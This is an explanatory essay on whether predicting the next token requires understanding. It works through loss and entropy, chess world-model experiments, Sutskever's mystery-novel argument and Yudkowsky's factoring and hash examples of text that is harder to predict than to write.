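# Does Predicting the Next Word Require Understanding? Sutskever's Mystery Novel and the Hash and Factoring Examples

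## What is next-token prediction, and what is a world model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them little by little to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. Researchers disagree about what a network must acquire to predict well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that a system able to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a mystery novel must have understood the novel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, added that some text is harder to predict than to write. Both arguments depend on the meaning of "predict", which is exact for a language model.

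### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) took measurements with OLMo 2, an open model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, its tokens average about 4.8 characters.

The network takes the text so far and, in a single run from input to output called a forward pass, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". Each forward pass uses a fixed amount of computation, so predicting a comma takes as much as predicting the answer to a hard sum.

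Training compares these probabilities with the token that the text really contained. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log₂ P(next token | all the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, the loss on that token is 1 bit. At 1/8 the loss is 3 bits, at 1/1024 it is 10, and if the model was certain of the correct token it is zero. The loss on a body of text is the average over all its tokens. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a fair choice among eight tokens. Comparing loss per token between developers requires care, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out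 in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token without making the predictions any better.

It may seem that a model with this penalty only ever looks one word ahead. The chain rule of probability shows otherwise. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

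P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This identity is exact, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, it gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The losses on the tokens are 1, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to the 6-bit loss on the whole text. So a predictor with the right probabilities at every step also has the right probabilities for entire novels. A connection between the first and last pages of a book affects the total loss, but only through the tokens it helps to predict.

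### The entropy floor

No predictor can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because the writer could have gone on in more than one way. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" three times in four and "coffee" once in four. A predictor that gives "tea" a probability of 3/4 and "coffee" 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. One that gives each word 1/2 averages 1 bit. One that gives "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1% averages 1.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever the word is "coffee". Matching the true frequencies gives the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, which is called the entropy floor and is 0.81 bits here.

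*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) states that, in general, a model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus an excess, which is never negative and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In the example, the excess is 0.19 bits for the even split and 0.86 bits for the overconfident predictor. The entropy is a property of the generator, the person or process that produced the text, so training can reduce only the excess.

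Nobody knows the floor for English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of printed passages and estimated about 1 bit per character, compared with roughly 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Language models give similar figures. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of about 3.7 bits per token. At three or four characters per token, that is also close to 1 bit per character. But a model's loss is only an upper bound on the floor, since a better model might have a lower loss on the same stories.

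The bound also depends on how much of the text the model has seen. Shannon thought that his figures levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain. They also found that during one model's training, its loss at short range settled quickly, while its loss at long range improved much more slowly. These are averages, and the long-range gains are small. Still, text from thousands of characters back does help to predict the next word, and models learn to use it, which gives some support to Sutskever's example of a detective story.

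Loss is still falling at the leading companies too. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of loss since GPT-3.5, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own unpublished code, so loss on fiction may behave differently. A steep fall also doesn't show how close the loss is to its minimum. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this unknown minimum as one difficulty with using perplexity to set limits on AI development.

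The definition of the floor allows a predictor unlimited computation. Every real model is a bounded predictor, meaning that its computation is limited. Some text may have a very low floor that no bounded predictor can get close to.

### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can be converted mechanically into a good compressor. The usual method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) works through the string "AIXI" as an example. Its toy model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so A narrows the interval to 0 to 0.45. The next letter, I, narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36, and the last two letters narrow it further. The code is a short binary number that picks out the final interval, in this case 0101010. The less likely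 a symbol is, the more it shrinks the interval and the more digits it adds to the code. The receiver recovers the text by running the same predictor and repeating the divisions. Mazor and colleagues calculate that the code for a whole text is at most 2 bits longer than the model's total loss on it, so lowering the loss amounts to shrinking the compressed file. They also prove that, conversely, any efficient compressor whose codes keep texts in alphabetical order yields a predictor at least as good.

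Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The comparison favors Chinchilla because it leaves out the size of the model, which a receiver needs to decompress the file. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed file and the weights together are fourteen times the size of the original.

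Many people connect prediction with intelligence partly because of compression. To compress a text, a program has to exploit its regularities, and the deeper regularities of a novel concern people, motives and events. Pachocki even says that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. But regularities can also be shallow. The file compressor gzip, which nobody thinks understands what it compresses, reduces the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, largely by finding repeated strings.

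### What training asks for and what it produces

Arguments about prediction often confuse the training objective, the best possible solution to it, the solution that training finds, and the text that the trained model produces. A small chess experiment helps distinguish them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in 16 million games played by humans, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks started from random weights, and nobody gave them the rules.

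The training objective here is a low loss on the next character, and it doesn't include winning or even playing legally. The best possible solution would match the true frequencies of human moves in every situation, including blunders. Training found one particular set of weights. In the larger network, these weights produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. No theorem guarantees that they work in the same way as the best possible solution would. To produce text, the network repeatedly draws a character from its probabilities and appends it to the input before the next forward pass. A model can therefore give the right answer a high probability and still produce a wrong one on a particular draw.

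Good prediction can even produce poor output. When Karvonen started games from boards with 20 random moves already played, the larger network won only 16.7% of them. Adding a pattern associated with strong players to its internal numbers raised this to 43.2%. One likely explanation is that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicted more weak moves even though it was able to play better.

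Millière and Buckner warn of a "redescription fallacy", in which people infer from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. A similar mistake in the opposite direction is to draw conclusions about a trained network directly from the fact that a perfect predictor of mystery novels would need to work out who did it. Most of the difficulty with Sutskever's argument lies in this step from a perfect predictor to the network that training actually produces.

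Next-token prediction on a huge body of text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human judgments of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write brings another forward pass, so they can solve problems that take more successive steps than a single pass can carry out. The argument that predicting text requires understanding therefore applies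 most directly to pretraining. A current assistant's skill is weaker evidence for that argument, because the later stages may have supplied part of the skill.

### World models

A chess transcript lists the moves but not the board positions. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) explains that to predict the next move, a language model has to track where the pieces stand, generate legal moves, and learn enough strategy to tell which legal move a player will choose. A network that does this using an internal board has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever the text describes. Millière and Buckner's similar definition requires that the relations among the internal states mirror those among the things represented, and that the system's success depend on that match.

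Evidence for a world model comes in three strengths. The weakest shows that the network encodes the information in a form an observer can read. Karvonen trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to identify the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probe was right for 99.6% of squares. The figure was about 75% on an untrained network with random weights, so training accounts for only the difference.

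Earlier researchers had used probes to recover real places and dates from language models and took the results as signs of an inner map or timeline. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that probes also score well on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Language models did better than this baseline, but much of their advantage came from placing items in the right country or century. When whole continents or periods were held out, no representation generalized well. The paper concludes that accurate probes can't establish that language models have world models, but it doesn't conclude that they lack them.

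Stronger evidence shows that the network uses the information it encodes to make its predictions. To test this, a researcher has to change the internal board and see how the moves change. Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's internal numbers, leaving the written transcript as it was. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the network went on moving that piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, but the percentage could not have risen this much if the internal board had no influence on the moves.

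The strongest evidence shows that the representation carries over to new tasks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that learned chess by imitating moves. It followed the rules even in positions very unlike those in its training data, but its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row at the start, and to Horde, in which one side has a crowd of pawns. Against human opponents online, however, it played Chess960 nearly as well as ordinary chess.

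Some authors set stricter standards for a world model. Millière and Buckner describe two: that the representation be consistent across the whole domain, rather than a patchwork of local rules, and that the system be able to use it to simulate possible futures before acting. "Understanding" is an even looser term, with no agreed definition. Authors in different disciplines use it for different things, some of which no experiment on a network's internal numbers could detect, so two people can accept every measurement of the chess network and still disagree about whether it understands chess.

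## What is Sutskever's mystery-novel argument?

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what predicting text has to do with understanding it. Sutskever answered with an example about a mystery novel, which appears in full in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose that a system has read the novel up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the culprit, and it must predict the next word, which is the name. A very good system might not be sure of the name, but it could narrow it down to "three choices or two choices", as an attentive reader can after thinking hard about the book. Sutskever argued that nobody could guess the name without going deep into the meaning of the novel, so a network that predicts it well must have understood something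 significant about the novel.

The example works because a reader has to use the plot to predict this word. At most points in a novel, grammar and familiar phrases narrow down the next word considerably. Here they show only that a name is coming, and the earlier chapters supply a list of characters to choose from.

Sutskever offered this as an intuitive argument, not a proof.

### Earlier versions

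Sutskever told the detective story at least a year before the podcast, in Scale AI's *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models*, a conversation with the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, posted on October 6, 2021. There, an ordinary reader hesitates between two suspects, while someone who has thought about the book very carefully leans towards one of them. Sutskever added that people at OpenAI had believed in a link between prediction and understanding "relatively early on". They had tested the idea by training networks to predict the next word or pixel, and one small network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews had begun to learn what the reviews meant. By this account, the argument came before the successful models and was part of the reason for building them, though Sutskever gave the account after they had succeeded.

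Sutskever made the general claim even earlier, in a March 2019 lecture quoted in Seabrook (2019), *The Next Word*, a New Yorker article about OpenAI's early model GPT-2. He said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding". The quotation doesn't mention a detective. It probably comes from the talk called "GPT-2" that Matroid's *ScaledML Media Archive* (2019) lists for a conference on March 27 and 28.

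When Seabrook asked about the remark, Sutskever said that he had used "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He then restated the claim, saying that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well has an incomplete understanding. Because this version allows for degrees of understanding, it applies to real models, none of which predicts perfectly, and even to weak ones such as GPT-2. After further training on The New Yorker's archive, GPT-2 continued a profile of Ernest Hemingway in a convincing imitation of the magazine's style, but put a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard.

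### Text as a projection of the world

Sutskever gave the fullest account of why prediction should lead to understanding on March 15, 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. GPT-4 had launched the day before (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023) provides a transcript. Sutskever said that a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced a text to compress the text's statistical correlations really well, even though it may seem to learn only the correlations. He called text "a projection of the world", roughly as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. He argued that people's motives, hopes and circumstances leave traces in what they write, and that a network recovers them in finer detail as it predicts the writing more accurately.

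He supported this with the example of color. A network trained only on text has never received any light, yet it can tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He explained that visual information leaks into text slowly, but that a network reads a great deal of text. By his estimate, a person hears one or two billion words in a lifetime, whereas a network can learn from trillions. Text is a projection of the world and loses some information, and Sutskever accepted that a network learns additional things from images. He thought the question was how much text it takes to replace other kinds of data, rather than where to draw a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach.

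He then told the detective story again, this time to explain why GPT-4 was better than its predecessor. He said that it predicted the next word more accurately and so understood more. Huang added that naming the murderer must take a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever replied more cautiously that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept either, and suggested that it might mean thinking a little longer and getting a better answer. He said that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet as good as its other abilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making such networks useful.

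Sutskever stated the claim most strongly in an interview that same month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to its creation. He reasoned that people behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a good enough predictor could deduce these from text. He used this to argue that predictors could surpass the people they learn from.

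For a mystery novel, however, the "underlying reality" is ambiguous, because no murder took place. An author chose the culprit's name while planning a plot, so a predictor might do well by learning how authors choose culprits, without tracking anyone's alibi.

In the same interview, Sutskever granted that models were bad at reasoning through several steps unless they could "think out loud" by writing the steps down. This is a problem for the detective story, because the model must give the name immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It can use the results of its forward passes on every earlier token, but it would have to work out much of the solution while reading, before being asked for the name.

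### Prediction as a stand-in for understanding

In the podcast, Greenberg suggested that understanding and prediction were two aspects of the same thing. Sutskever agreed, but said that understanding is "nebulous" and that it is hard to tell whether a system understands a given concept. He said it is easy to measure how well a network guesses the next word, and to improve it. He repeated the point in April 2023 in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), calling prediction the way to "operationalize" understanding, meaning to replace a vague idea with something researchers can measure.

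This was useful advice for engineers because it gave them a number to improve, but it creates a difficulty for the argument. If "understanding" just means predicting well, the conclusion is true by definition and the detective story adds nothing. If it means something more, someone has to show that a system that predicts well also understands in that fuller sense. The detective story seems to be an attempt to show this, which suggests that Sutskever had the more demanding meaning in mind, even though he declined to define the term.

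### Shannon's experiment and Branwen's pretraining thesis

Researchers had connected prediction with knowledge long before OpenAI existed. In Shannon's 1951 experiments, people used their knowledge of English to guess letters in a text. Shannon used their guesses to measure the text's uncertainty, with better guesses indicating less uncertainty.

Sixty years later, Ronan Collobert and colleagues revisited Shannon's experiment in a passage that Branwen (2020) quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. They pointed out that Shannon's subjects had relied on everything they knew about the language and the world. Simple statistical models that counted short sequences of characters did only slightly worse. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing this small gap. Shannon's experiment can't answer that question, because it shows that knowledge of the world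 helps people to predict, not that a machine needs the same knowledge to predict equally well.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, wrote the essay after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It sets out what Branwen calls the pretraining thesis. People constantly produce text, and what they write depends on logic, cause and effect, and objects staying where someone put them. A model learning to predict this text picks up the easy patterns first. It learns which letters are common, then which words exist, which words go together, and how pronouns match names. After that, most of its remaining mistakes come where a human reader would have to think. It may predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, forget that a character has died, or lose track of what a dozen schemers at a dinner party want from one another. Each of these mistakes adds very little to the average loss, but Branwen argued that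 the last small improvements require intelligence. By this reasoning, naming the culprit in a mystery would be among the last things a model learns.

Branwen also explained why the thesis had never seemed convincing. It was "logically impeccable", but it felt like a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the thesis doesn't show that a real model would ever reach that loss. Learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, vastly larger networks, or a completely different design. Or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. Branwen compared the thesis to AIXI, a theoretical solution to AI that would take an impossibly large computer to run. GPT-3's performance, rather than any improvement in the argument, changed Branwen's mind.

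### The premises

Sutskever never listed his premises. Filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The culprit's name depends on the clues in the novel.
2. No shortcut predicts such names well across novels that the system has not seen.
3. So a system that does predict them well has represented the clues and what follows from them.
4. A system that has represented the clues and what follows from them understands the novel, at least to some real degree.
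5. Training on next-token prediction pushes models towards predicting such names well.

Steps 1 to 4 lead to the conditional claim that if a system predicts culprits well, it understands the novels. This could be true even if nobody ever built such a system. A separate, factual claim is that trained models do predict culprits well. Step 5 supports the factual claim but doesn't establish it, since training can push a model toward predicting well without getting it there.

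The two claims are easy to confuse. When Sutskever told Greenberg the story in 2022, he also mentioned that GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 words. That is a small part of a novel, so the best-known language model of the day could not have attempted the task, and the story supported only the conditional claim. With Huang, he made the factual claim, saying that GPT-4 predicted better and therefore understood more. But GPT-4's advantage was an average over all kinds of words, very few of which name a murderer.

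The first premise fails for some novels. An author may hold back the decisive clue until the last page, or leave two suspects equally likely. Even an ideal predictor would then have to spread its probability over several names. Sutskever allows for this by mentioning two or three suspects, so the objection mostly restricts the argument to mysteries that a reader could solve.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. One shortcut is memory, since a model trained on the novel, or on a review that gives away the ending, can simply recall the culprit's name. The premise therefore has to be about unseen novels. Another shortcut is convention. If authors tend to choose a prominent character whom nobody suspects, a model could beat chance by learning that habit. People who argue that a system can predict accurately without a world model are disputing this premise, and tests on mysteries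 outside a model's training data can show how well it can guess the culprit from convention alone.

Earlier in the podcast, Sutskever gave a reason to be careful about this argument. He recalled that people used to think a computer that could play chess could also do many other amazing things. Chess turned out to be a narrow task. His confidence that naming the culprit is not a narrow task rests on a similar intuition.

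Branwen offers the best reply, that shortcuts become less useful as the data grows. Early in training, a network can lower its loss by memorizing particular sums, which is easier than learning to add. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorize. Eventually a table of answers takes up more of the network than a general method would, and the simplest way to predict the sums is to do the arithmetic. The reply is weaker for detective fiction, because there are far fewer mystery novels than sums and no short, exact rule for solving them. A model therefore gains less by giving up rough conventions.

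Step 3 is an inference from the first two premises, but researchers can also test it directly by looking for the representations inside trained networks, as Karvonen did with the chessboard. Someone who thinks that understanding also requires conscious experience, or contact with the things that words refer to, will reject premise 4, and no improvement in prediction would answer that objection.

Premise 5 is about training, and all of Branwen's doubts from 2020 were about this premise. One objection is that the culprit's name is a tiny part of a novel, so a model gains very little by getting it right. Another is that some text may take more computation to predict than any real network has. Yudkowsky's examples of prime factors and hashes are the most extreme cases of this problem. Neither objection refutes the conditional claim, because both concern only whether training can produce the kind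 of predictor it describes.

### What Sutskever has said since

By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company, SSI, and had become much more critical of what current training methods produce. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this obvious and very fundamental. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that AIs make. He described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains.

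Sutskever compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. He blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, because developers choose the tasks for it partly to raise scores on well-known tests. He also said that it is very hard to know how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that a model may make a mistake simply because that data happened to give it too little support. This gives some reason to doubt the second premise, because if success depends on how much similar text a model has read, a correct guess about the culprit is weaker evidence that the model followed the clues.

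In these remarks, Sutskever limited his argument but didn't retract the conditional claim. He now denies that today's training gives models the depth of understanding that people get from far less data, though he still described the pretraining data as the whole world "projected by people onto text". A defender of the argument can also say that a model which generalizes badly will predict badly on unfamiliar novels, so the conditional claim doesn't apply to it. But this defense makes the claim less informative about the models that exist.

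Sutskever had raised a similar concern in the 2023 talk at Stanford eCorner, where he said that a person could learn calculus from about two textbooks and 200 exercises, while a network needed a very large number of books. He added that networks were starting to learn faster as they improved. In the 2025 interview, he doubted that making models a hundred times larger would transform everything, and thought the field needed new ideas. The interview took place before the steep fall in pretraining loss that Cotra and colleagues reported for 2026. That fall by itself isn't enough to refute his criticism, because a model can get better at predicting text on average and still apply little of what it has learned to unfamiliar problems.

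## What do the factoring and hash examples add?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that, contrary to a common view, a language model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He said this job could require more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of the text had.

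The view Yudkowsky opposed seems natural, because a network that only learns to continue text as people would has no obvious reason to learn anything people can't do. A few weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might let models match human performance but not surpass it. A commenter on the essay recalled skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous networks had to stop at human level, because "the internet itself is human-level intelligence".

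### Factoring from left to right

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply together to make it. Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Whoever writes an entry can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

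The writer of the entry (8051, 83, 97) did one multiplication. Suppose a predictor cannot factor but knows that both factors are two-digit primes and that the smaller comes first. If it gives each of the 21 two-digit primes a probability of 1/21, its loss on "83" is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. Even a rough sense of size would lower this loss by ruling out candidates such as 11, since no two-digit number times 11 comes near 8051. A predictor that can factor gives "83" a probability close to 1 and loses almost nothing. The whole penalty for being unable to factor falls on the first prime, because the second can then be found by dividing 8051 by 83.

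With numbers this small, anyone with a calculator could try all 21 candidates, but the penalty grows with the length of the primes. There are 2¹⁰²³ numbers that take exactly 1,024 binary digits to write, and roughly one in 710 of them is prime. A predictor that can only guess among these primes has a loss of about 1,014 bits on the first prime. The second prime still adds no loss. Yet the entropy floor for both primes, given their product, is zero, because a number can be factored into primes in only one way. The text contains all the information needed to predict the primes, but the predictor has no feasible way to extract it.

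If the same entry had the primes first, as (83, 97, 8051), the predictor would only have to multiply. Both orders have the same entropy floor, by the chain rule. There are 210 pairs of different two-digit primes, so if the writer picks a pair at random, the floor for the whole entry is log₂ 210, or 7.7 bits. Those bits fall on whichever comes first, the primes or the product. A predictor that can multiply but not factor can therefore reach the floor only when the primes come first.

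Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tried this on real networks in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. They made 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000 followed by their product. One network learned to predict the strings forwards and an identical one learned to predict them backwards. The forward network reached the lowest possible loss on the two primes and had a loss of about 6.6 bits on the product, so it had learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward network received the product first. Its loss on the larger prime was 12.1 bits, compared with 13.0 for guessing without the product, so it had extracted less than one bit from a number that completely determines the answer. Once it also had the larger prime, its loss on the smaller one was only 0.03 bits, so it had learned to divide.

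The same researchers trained networks forwards and backwards on ordinary text. The backward networks did slightly worse in every language tested, by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French for one size of network. Ordinary text is therefore a little easier to predict in the order people write it. Strings like Yudkowsky's, which are much harder to predict forwards than backwards, are probably rare.

### Hashes

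A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. Many websites store hashes of their users' passwords instead of the passwords. They can check a password by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash, and a thief who steals the list doesn't get the passwords directly. The protection relies on a good hash function being a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert.

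Yudkowsky's second example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, the text that produced it. It has the same structure as the factoring example. The writer chooses a text, runs the function and puts the result first, while the predictor has to recover the text from the result. If each plaintext is eight random lowercase letters, a predictor that cannot invert the hash loses 256 bits on the hash, which it cannot distinguish from random characters, and another 37.6 bits on the letters. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out which hashes can occur, and would lose only 37.6 bits on the whole entry.

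Yudkowsky contrasts this task with the training of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Even if the second network can compute hashes, the first could pass its check by picking a text, hashing it, and writing the hash before the text, without ever inverting a hash. Producing a valid pair of its own doesn't lower a language model's training loss, which depends on the particular text that came next.

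A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that a language model could in principle use the same trick to generate text, by choosing a phrase internally and then writing its hash, but that next-token training would select against this. The hash of the chosen phrase would almost never match the one in the training text, so the model does better by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters. The trained model would then write a meaningless hash followed by unrelated text, whereas a person with a hash program can produce a correct pair in a second. So training on the harder task of predicting such pairs doesn't guarantee that a model can do the easier task of producing one.

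### Reports, mistakes and rap battles

Yudkowsky meant the lists as extreme cases of something common. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story records the events of a particular day. The writers learned these things by observation, but a predictor has to work them out in advance, which perhaps no human could do.

He and Nate Soares, the co-author of his 2025 book on the dangers of AI, later gave a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the book's website. A doctor's report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and is about to give the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%. The next word is "normal", so the loss is 2.3 bits, and training slightly strengthens whatever in the network favored that word. The model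 had to use some medical reasoning to predict a result that the doctor only had to copy from a laboratory report.

In this example, unlike in factoring, the earlier text may not determine what comes next, because a patient's symptoms can be consistent with more than one ammonia level. If so, even a perfect predictor would have some loss, and a better understanding of medicine would reduce the loss only as far as the symptoms allow. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the same website, gives an example closer to factoring. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. He could look at the sky, so he didn't need to know the laws that govern the planet's motion, and he never discovered them. A model trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked out how planets move.

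Yudkowsky argued that a model learns to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough can imitate that person's mistakes without being as error-prone herself.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar in *Playing Dumb*. They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts a human player's next chess move from the position and the player's rating. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one. Probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal numbers with about 96% accuracy, and the rating hardly affected that accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which converts those internal numbers into a choice of move. With the rating set below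 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So when Maia-2 predicted a novice's blunder, its internal numbers still contained most of the information it needed to find a better move.

This supports the point about the actress, but only up to a level of play that the network had already shown. Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the researchers chose positions that it solves when told to predict a strong player. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained only on novices' games would know more than novices do.

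Yudkowsky also points to text that people worked on for hours or days. Someone may take an hour to write a rap battle, but a model has to predict each word in a single forward pass, as if it were improvising, which is harder than writing with time to revise. But a demanding task doesn't help a model much if the text leaves out the steps that made the task manageable for its author. *Process vs. Product* argues that training on finished books, without the drafting and editing behind them, leaves models poorly prepared for complex work that people do by trial and revision.

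In Yudkowsky's last example, someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo," which involves no hidden fact about nature. He imagines a mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online, and can give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Such a mind could impersonate the speaker very well and would obviously be much more intelligent than the speaker. Yudkowsky made clear that he was not saying GPT models had reached this level.

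### What the examples establish

All these examples support the conclusion that the training objective does not limit a model to human ability. Wherever a text contains something that its writer could not have predicted but a more capable predictor could, a model can lower its loss by becoming more capable than the writer. Even a model that matched the best human writers in every way could still lower its loss by learning to do things that none of them can.

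The conclusion doesn't imply that training will ever find the abilities that would lower the loss, and a bounded predictor will fail on products of long primes and on good hashes however much training rewards success. It also doesn't imply that the abilities would be general. A network that learned to factor ten-digit numbers would be better at factoring than nearly everyone who writes on the internet, but it wouldn't understand anything else better as a result.

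Yudkowsky put the point more strongly, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of the essay that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPT's task. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer the Google engineers.

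There is now direct evidence that predicting text and writing it are different skills. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports the result in its title and rejects an earlier comparison that had put people ahead, partly because that comparison scored people and the model on different texts. If models already predicted text better than people while still writing worse, then human-level prediction was never an upper limit for models. But this also means that a model can outperform people on the training task without outperforming them at much else.

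### Predicting someone wiser

Whether predictors will actually become more capable than the people they learn from is a separate question. When Patel raised it, Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. No such person may exist, but he thought the model could probably extrapolate. Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. A model that has learned how people's thoughts and characteristics lead to their behavior could combine those characteristics in a new way and predict the result. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

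This is harder for a model than predicting existing text. Training corrects a model's guesses about real people, but no text shows what the imaginary person would have said. The model may produce an ordinary person's idea of wisdom, which would sound impressive but contain no new insight.

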